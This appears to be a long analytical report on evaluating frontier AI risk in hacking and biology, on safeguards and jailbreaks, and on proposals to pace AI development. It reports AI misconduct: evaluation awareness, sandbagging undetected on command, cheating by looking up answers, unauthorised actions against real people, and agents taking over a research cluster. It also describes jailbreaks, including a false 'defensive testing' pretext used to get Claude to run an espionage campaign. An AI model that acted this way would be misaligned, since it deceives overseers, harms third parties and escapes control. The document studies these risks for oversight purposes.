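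Irregular also tested Astra on current, real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra met the objective in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That casts some doubt on OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra, which depends on success against hardened systems. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by a hardened system, and OpenAI's experts may have been better at getting the model to perform. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra broke into a browser whose sandbox (the layer that confines a web page's code) was switched off, so a real attack would have needed another step. OpenAI, by contrast, reported a complete attack on a hardened browser. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests are a reason for OpenAI to publish more of its evidence, though they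 don't prove that OpenAI rated Astra too high.

### How tests miss abilities

Testers often stop a test too soon to see what the model can do. AISI measured the effect by changing how many tokens a model could use on each hacking task, then estimating the longest task, in human working time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who set one that low would have recorded only failures.

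An attacker could easily afford a budget of 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so a tester can't assume the model has reached its limit just because progress looks slow. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

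More computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. It made little difference on a test of health questions. The gap between test results and what a model could do is probably smaller for biological advice, because the model can't see the results of the user's experiments.

Tests also go out of date when somebody improves the model or the tools around it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which attackers improved an agent's performance by more than 40% without spending more on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the stronger version of Mythos Preview in April. AISI's first published results were therefore for a weaker model than the one the partners were using.

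A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and then hide an ability or behave unusually well. How often this happens is hard to measure, but in April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, worked out who its operator probably was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. AISI's initial countermeasures didn't prevent this. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would have used the information to distort a test. But OpenAI treats such awareness as a limit on its alignment results for Astra. When told to, Astra could also fail tests without being noticed.

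Success in a test is usually better evidence than failure, since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake a working exploit. But evaluators still have to check how the model succeeded, because a model that finds the answer online may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and some agents in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study looked up published solutions.

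A model that mistakes the real world for a test can also be dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI couldn't tell how far the agent responsible believed it was in a fictional scenario.

### When models pass every test

A test is most useful to a cautious developer when the model fails it. If a model with good tools and plenty of time can't do simple hacking tasks, the developer can argue that it couldn't carry out a serious attack. AISI published a template for such arguments in November 2024. The developer can no longer argue this once the model passes nearly all the tests.

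This has already happened with AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the 2.5-million-token limit, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer estimate how much more these models could do.

The developer then has to show that its safeguards are good enough or rely on expert judgement. OpenAI did both with Astra, and Anthropic had reached a similar point in biology.

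Saturated tests also make unequal models look alike. Epoch AI found that some sceptics had dismissed Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking benchmarks. Some of them had looked at results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. When Epoch AI included newer, harder tests, which mostly measured skill at building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough (the interval is 3 to 13 months), but a company that used only the old tests might have given both models the same safeguards.

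Harder tests are useful for ranking models, at least for a while. For one set of long attack scenarios, Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, and Irregular later reported 59% for Astra. But these scores don't show whether serious harm becomes likely at 30%, at 60% or not at all.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that test networks with AI defenders will take longer to saturate, because better models will improve both attack and defence. Scores on such a network would measure the balance between the two, which is closer to what determines harm. But a developer would have to decide whose defences to copy, and a hospital's would give very different results from a large bank's.

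Evidence from actual use can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The total exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The model might have been much better at finding flaws, or people might have spent far more on looking for them, helped by free usage from Anthropic. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Such evidence also arrives only after people have access to the model, which is too late for the first decision about who should get it.

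### The trial that would settle most

The main open question about hacking is how well models do against good defenders. Researchers can study that on isolated networks with paid security teams, and AISI has said it is building networks with active defences. Measuring how much harm a model could do in biology would require a larger experiment.

The most useful study would repeat the Boston trial with several models that range from weak to strong on written biology tests. One group of novices would use only the internet, and each other group would also use one of the models. If people with higher-scoring models succeeded more often in the laboratory, developers could set a capability threshold with some confidence. If success barely changed as the scores rose, the written tests would be a poor guide to danger. Participants should also have to choose and order harmless substitutes for the materials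 an attacker would need.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a study would need roughly 320 people in each group. With one group for each of three models and an internet group, that makes about 1,280 people. If they all attended as many sessions as the Boston volunteers, they would spend about 200,000 hours in the laboratory.

Trials like this also lag behind model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when developers had already released better models. A larger trial would probably take longer. But if it established how scores on written tests relate to laboratory success, developers could apply that relationship to later models, at least until those models went far beyond the range the trial covered.

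The ethical limits are harder to overcome. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so somebody would still have to judge how much harder that is than making a harmless substitute. The trial would give more than a thousand people practice in skills that a few of them might misuse, so the researchers would need to vet them. Publishing a detailed account of what worked could also help attackers. Hong and colleagues asked advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess that risk before publishing.

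Even a perfect trial with novices would provide little evidence of how much a model could help experts make novel weapons. The specialists described in Anthropic's threshold for such weapons are too rare to recruit in the numbers needed for a randomised trial.

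## Do safeguards and user checks stop a determined attacker?

A dangerous ability matters less if attackers can't use it. A developer can sell even a very capable model to the public if its safeguards hold, but if they fail, the model is about as dangerous as it would be without them.

A model may remain almost as capable after an attacker gets past its refusals. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI reports that, with its blocking systems off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking test under the best jailbreak it found, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the blocking systems on, the attack at first succeeded 10% of the time. It never succeeded after OpenAI strengthened them, which OpenAI could do only because it knew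 about the attack.

### What each layer stops

Developers use several layers of protection, since one layer may catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it stops | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | People who simply ask, and many who use known tricks | New tricks, and anyone who can retrain the model |
| Classifiers that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity | Dangerous answers that the model would otherwise have given | Subjects in which permitted and forbidden work look alike |
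| Account monitoring | People whose requests look harmless one at a time but not together | Work spread over several accounts, and harm done before anyone reviews them |
| Identity checks | Anonymous users, and banned users who try to return | Stolen accounts, and people whose credentials are real |
| Protection of the weights | Copies that would run without any of the other layers | Insiders, and intruders in the developer's network |

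Refusals have improved a lot. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreak prompts that other models had written. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biological category, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison favours Astra, because the prompts targeted older models. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to create Astra's training data, so Astra had not just learned to recognise one model's prompts.

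OpenAI's classifiers work in two stages. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower one decides whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the hacking ones. A universal jailbreak that gets one request through will probably get the next one through too. An attacker who needs five hacking requests to get through would therefore probably succeed more often than about once in 3,600 tries, which would be the rate if each miss were independent.

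OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects serious misuse to take many exchanges. It expects a novice to need repeated help in the laboratory and a hacking agent to need dozens or hundreds of steps. An attacker who had to invent a new trick for each step would make slow progress and give the company many chances to notice.

When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can restrict it, make the model more cautious or ban the user. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool because security researchers and biologists may trigger the same warnings as attackers. It is even coarser when a business resells the model to its own customers. OpenAI may then have to restrict honest customers too, unless the business attaches an identifier to each customer's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person.

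To protect the weights, OpenAI limits who can access them, encrypts the saved versions of Astra, restricts the data that can leave its network, and has teams looking for intruders and disloyal staff. However, its description of these controls includes no results from simulated thefts, so outsiders have much less evidence about them than about refusals and classifiers. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents took over a research cluster, is a reason for concern, even though OpenAI has since tightened its controls.

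### Outside stress tests

The most extensive public tests come from the UK's AISI, whose staff pose as attackers with the cooperation of leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Some systems had become much harder to break, though. AISI compared two released six months apart. Its experts got forbidden answers about biology from the first in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting them from the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Other recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

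More capable models aren't automatically harder to misuse. AISI compared models' scores on a general test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The developer's investment in defences seemed to matter far more. A company therefore can't assume the safeguards on its last model will be good enough for a more capable one.

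Anthropic's most encouraging result came in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Classifiers that cost little to run screen everything and pass anything suspicious to more expensive ones. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight of the researchers' target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. That is a demanding definition of success, because an attack that got seven such answers would have counted as a failure. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and cost a fortieth as much to run as the researchers' baseline. Low running costs and few refusals also help security, because they give a company less reason to weaken the filter.

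A month later, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Thousands of hours of human testing may be a poor guide to how long a system's safeguards will hold, because automation can make the next attack much easier to develop.

In 2026 tests, experts could still quickly break the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each of several rounds of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find more like them.

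These testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which a criminal would get. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more time than they did.

Two months later, four private testing firms found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI's own searches found some that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has acted on those too. This looks like progress, but AISI's results for GPT-5.6 and the firms' results for Astra aren't directly comparable because different people ran the tests.

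The American government also has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025) summarises OpenAI's account of how CAISI looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT agent. In the same period, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to repairs. AISI says its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic that year found dozens of vulnerabilities.

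### Why biology is easier to guard than hacking

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Since the model was the same, the difference lay in how well its developer had defended each subject.

This is partly because developers have spent more on biology. But biology is also easier to protect, because few customers, or even biologists, need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

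Hacking has no such narrow subject to block. OpenAI lets ordinary users look for flaws in code, fix bugs and learn about attacks, because defenders do these things every day. It forbids long automated searches for flaws and linked attacks on other people's live systems. Whether a request is allowed often depends on who owns the target and how much of the work the model does by itself, and a classifier may not be able to tell either from one request. This probably explains part of the gap between the 94.8% and 80.6% detection rates, although the two sets of examples may also have differed in difficulty.

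A developer can respond by blocking more, but this also hinders honest users. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models. It admitted that the safeguards would cause friction for legitimate users, and let them retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

Even in biology, stricter safeguards can block more harmless requests. SecureBio tested Astra, with its safeguards active, on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The harmful requests that got through weren't equally dangerous, and OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need many useful answers rather than one. Still, Astra failed to refuse about one in six harmful requests, which is too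 many for refusals alone to justify releasing a model that could help someone cause a pandemic.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and investigated. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

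The attackers told Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, this got them past the model's safety features, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations, and shared its findings with governments and other companies. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that Anthropic introduced new classifiers and updated its detection systems to flag similar patterns.

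This account calls for some caution, because Anthropic holds the records of what Claude did, and outsiders can't easily check who was behind the campaign or how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90%. Claude's share of the difficult work may also have been smaller, if people made the few decisions that mattered most. Anthropic also benefits when customers believe that AI is powerful enough to be worth buying for defence. But it had little reason to invent an admission that its own product had helped to attack people.

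Whoever the operators were, the case shows that a developer can learn little from what users say about themselves. An honest security firm would have given the same explanation, and it was easy for the attackers to lie. A developer needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as proof that the target's owner has agreed to the test. Identity checks help only partly, because a real security firm can still attack someone who hasn't hired it.

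The group's activity led to its detection. This is an argument for monitoring whole accounts, even though the monitoring came too late to protect all the targets.

There have been other cases of misuse besides this campaign. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malware research, links to an Anthropic misuse report from September 2026 and lists 37 of the company's group labels under that report. The list shows that many people keep trying, but we can't tell from it whether misuse is growing, because a company that looks harder will find more.

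### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most restricted model, on 7 April, the day the company announced it. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, which supplies AI training services, to guess where the model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

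The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic had carefully chosen which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but that didn't stop someone from getting in through a supplier. It was lucky that the group didn't use the model for hacking, and this may also have helped the group stay unnoticed, since monitoring for attacks would have had little to detect.

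Still, this was much less serious than theft of the weights, because the model ran on systems where Anthropic or its supplier could cut off access.

Programmes for trusted users face a similar danger from stolen accounts, which OpenAI accounts for in its plans for Astra. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A thief would therefore gain far more from an approved account than from an ordinary one, unless monitoring caught the change in behaviour. This is a good reason for OpenAI to require passkeys.

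User checks also can't screen for facts they don't record. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Paganini (2026), in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*, reports that the company couldn't reliably tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it removed both models for everyone.

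Anthropic objected that the order rested on a narrow jailbreak, which produces limited results in particular circumstances. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, according to AI News. The distinction is sensible because a narrow jailbreak gives an attacker much less, but it can still be serious if it covers the one step an attacker is stuck on.

### Raising the cost and buying time

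Supporters of safeguards don't claim they are unbreakable. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. AISI argues that strong protections on the most capable and widely used models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period for defenders to prepare after they learn that an ability is coming and before attackers can use it in practice. AISI expects this buffer to be temporary, because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper and somebody will eventually release one without good protections.

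How much the buffer helps depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work is trivial for an intelligence agency or a criminal gang, but a much bigger obstacle for a lone novice who wouldn't know where to begin, and AISI expects such a person to take far longer. The reply is therefore most convincing for known biological weapons, where developers worry mainly about novices and the filters are strongest. It is weaker for hacking, where many attackers are skilled and patient and the filters miss more.

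The time it takes to find a jailbreak can also overstate the effort each attacker needs, because people share jailbreaks. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and a thousand people use it, that works out to about 25 seconds each. The developer then has to find the jailbreak and fix it quickly. Open sharing makes this easier, since the developer can read the same forums. Some companies also run bounty programmes to learn about new jailbreaks. A group that keeps its jailbreak secret may be able to use it for much longer.

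Developers could help test the reply by publishing how long each serious jailbreak worked before they fixed it, and how much banned attackers had achieved by the time of the ban. If most attackers had already done what they intended, monitoring would be delaying them very little.

Researchers should also measure the effect of safeguards on novices, since most of the published times come from experts. A repeat of the Boston laboratory trial could add a group that uses models with classifiers on and is allowed to try to get round them. Comparing this group with one using unprotected models would show how much the safeguards reduce the help that the models give.

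The last thing to check is whether defenders use the time that restrictions give them. For hacking, this means counting how many serious flaws found by restricted models are fixed on computers in use before attackers exploit them.

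## Does holding a model back help if others release similar ones?

A restriction gains time only until somebody else releases a similar model without one. If criminals can download a rival's model that writes the same exploits, a developer that keeps its own model private mostly inconveniences honest customers. The value of holding back depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do without it.

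The size of that risk depends on the baseline. For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A developer could instead compare it with today's internet, or with the best models its rivals now offer. A model that looks dangerous compared with 2021 tools can look harmless compared with rivals' current models.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a hundred people a year attempt a terrible attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success with the tools of 2021. Five companies then release models one after another, and each model raises that chance by 0.08 percentage points. Every company refuses to release a model that would add more than 0.1 expected successful attacks a year.

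| Release (all figures invented) | Expected attacks per year | Added since the previous release | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | – | – |
| First | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Fourth | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Fifth | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

If each company compares its model with the previous release, all five models pass, and the expected number of attacks rises fivefold. If they compare with 2021 instead, only the first passes.

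But using the 2021 baseline can lead the fifth company to overestimate what it would achieve by holding back. Once the other four models are available to everyone, withholding the fifth prevents 0.08 attacks a year, not 0.4. A moving baseline therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of one release. A limit on total risk still requires a fixed baseline, which captures the combined effect of the whole industry's releases.

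The moving baseline fails badly when two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month. Each can argue that its own release adds no risk because the other company will release its model anyway. If both act on this argument, risk rises by the full amount, and neither company's assessment includes the increase.

### The marginal-risk method

The best-known method for estimating marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published in 2024. They designed it for models with published weights, and it has six steps:

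1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much the model adds to the risk, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

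For a model that finds software flaws, an assessor would start with the automated tools attackers already use and how quickly companies repair their software. The assessor would then estimate how many more break-ins the model would cause once defenders had used it too. This is better than showing that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether a search engine also gives it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including hacking and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

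The main objection is the risk creep shown in the table. An assessor who counts last year's open models as existing risk will find that this year's add little, and can find the same every year while the total risk grows. But the six steps don't require comparing a model only with the present. An assessor can also report the added risk since a fixed date, which would show how much the total has changed. The lack of evidence is harder to fix, because people who want to publish a model and people who want to stop them can both cite it.

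The method also works much better for misuse than for harm that models cause on their own. An attacker who already has one good hacking model gains little from a second. But if two companies each run agents with a 1% yearly chance of escaping and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2% a year, and either company can roughly halve that risk by shutting its agents down. So a rival's careless release is a poor reason to run a model the developer can't control, though it may be a fair reason to relax a filter on biology questions.

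### What companies say about their rivals

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to define a dangerous ability and a moving one to decide how much protection it needs. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that field, but only if:

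- it has concluded that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. After a reckless release, almost any reduction in OpenAI's safeguards would add little to the overall risk, and OpenAI may not have to do much to be more protective than the least careful developer.

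OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, which could be difficult. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI could test what a rival's public model refuses to do, but not the security around the rival's weights or the controls on its training runs.

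Google was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its reason was that safeguards have less value to society if few companies use them. Meta has moved the other way, and under its 2026 framework it no longer counts rivals' models among the existing tools when deciding whether an outcome is new.

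Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

There is some evidence that other developers will release models even when one holds back. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This evidently didn't persuade Google to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's later proposals.

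Anthropic's strategy gives some support to critics of the change, such as Nathan Calvin. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argues for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, a promise to pause can influence rivals even when one company's pause would do little by itself, and removing the promise gives up that influence.

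Anthropic has since held back without a promise. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker reports that no safety incident had triggered the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues by its own count, a number that means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

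Anthropic can still change its mind. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, where the company says that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". It would be unwise to count on Anthropic slowing down, whether for investment decisions or for safety.

### How long a head start lasts

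Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI put the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks in the study that tested GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 failed to finish AISI's simulated network attack, which suggests that the lag can be longer for the most dangerous work. An average over many short tasks may therefore make open models seem closer than they are.

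Amodei gives a similar picture of closed models. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

If AISI's range holds for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open model with similar hacking skill would appear between early August and early November. This is only a rough guide, partly because withholding a model may itself lengthen the lag. Developers can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's answers (distillation), but they can't collect answers from a model they can't use. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation. If developers of similar models rely heavily on distillation, withholding a model delays them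 longer than the measured lag suggests.

A few months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but very little time to prepare for a new pathogen.

Epoch AI found a rise in serious flaws reported by organisations using Mythos Preview, which is the best evidence so far that holding a model back helps. But it counted reports rather than repairs on computers in use, so its figures don't show how much defenders gained from attackers having to wait.

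Researchers could measure that more directly. When an open model matches the skill of one that a developer had restricted, researchers could use it to look for flaws in two versions of the same software, one from the day the restriction began and one from the day the open model appeared. If it found many serious flaws in the old version but few in the new one, defenders would have used the time well. Researchers would also need to check how many organisations had installed the new version.

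### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

If one company can gain only a few months by holding a model back, several companies acting together might gain more. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

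Amodei doesn't want to halt training. His first step is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let in. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

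He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it to improve alignment. He says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Extra time is more useful now because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

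In November Amodei added a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. Under Anthropic's own rule, a newly trained model that advances the frontier can't work on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

A waiting period limits how many times a year one generation of models can help build the next. Even if training and research took no time, Anthropic's present 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, and the 90-day wait in the law Amodei wants would allow four. Only the 14-day wait would permit a new generation every four weeks, the pace OpenAI uses to illustrate its Critical level for AI research. Neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last.

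What companies hold back also matters. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed pacing but said that research was unlikely to slow, though firms could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would give defenders time to prepare for misuse. But it would not help prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, which came from models in testing, and companies could still use their best models to build better ones.

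### Perplexity as a shared measure

To agree on a limit, companies need a way of telling when a model has reached it. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the industry track how well its models predict a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to do this.

The measure works as follows. A tester gives the model a text that it didn't see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

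log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a score of 0.76 to about 47%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says OpenAI took its scores on a fixed sample of the company's code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell:

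| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities expected, though OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and not pass it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he expects monitoring to progress more slowly.

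The measure has a serious gap, because training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Such a limit could also lead companies to put more effort into later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and proposes using other measurements as well.

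Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own warning that developers use different training data and test sets. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small improvements in perplexity near that limit will mean larger jumps in intelligence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* mentions Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

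Some comparisons are still possible. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to its test set, reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the information needed per byte of text instead, so that companies with different tokens can compare results. Ajeya Cotra of METR also supported basing limits on perplexity.

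Deciding where to set the first limit is a bigger difficulty. Pachocki gave no figure or date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so any figure would be partly a guess. Agreeing on one could still be worthwhile, because companies would have to stop at the same point and look for unexpected abilities.

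### The case against slowing down

Opponents argue that a slowdown would benefit whoever refuses to join it. Before the Hugging Face attack, Amodei himself thought a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

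Amodei's own figures make this objection hard to dismiss. A six-week delay uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, which a cautious country could accept. The extra year or two he hopes for is at least as long as the whole lead. To gain that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to persuade China to slow down too, or slow China down through controls on advanced chips and better protection against theft and distillation. Amodei supports all of these. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if American companies stop producing advances for others to follow.

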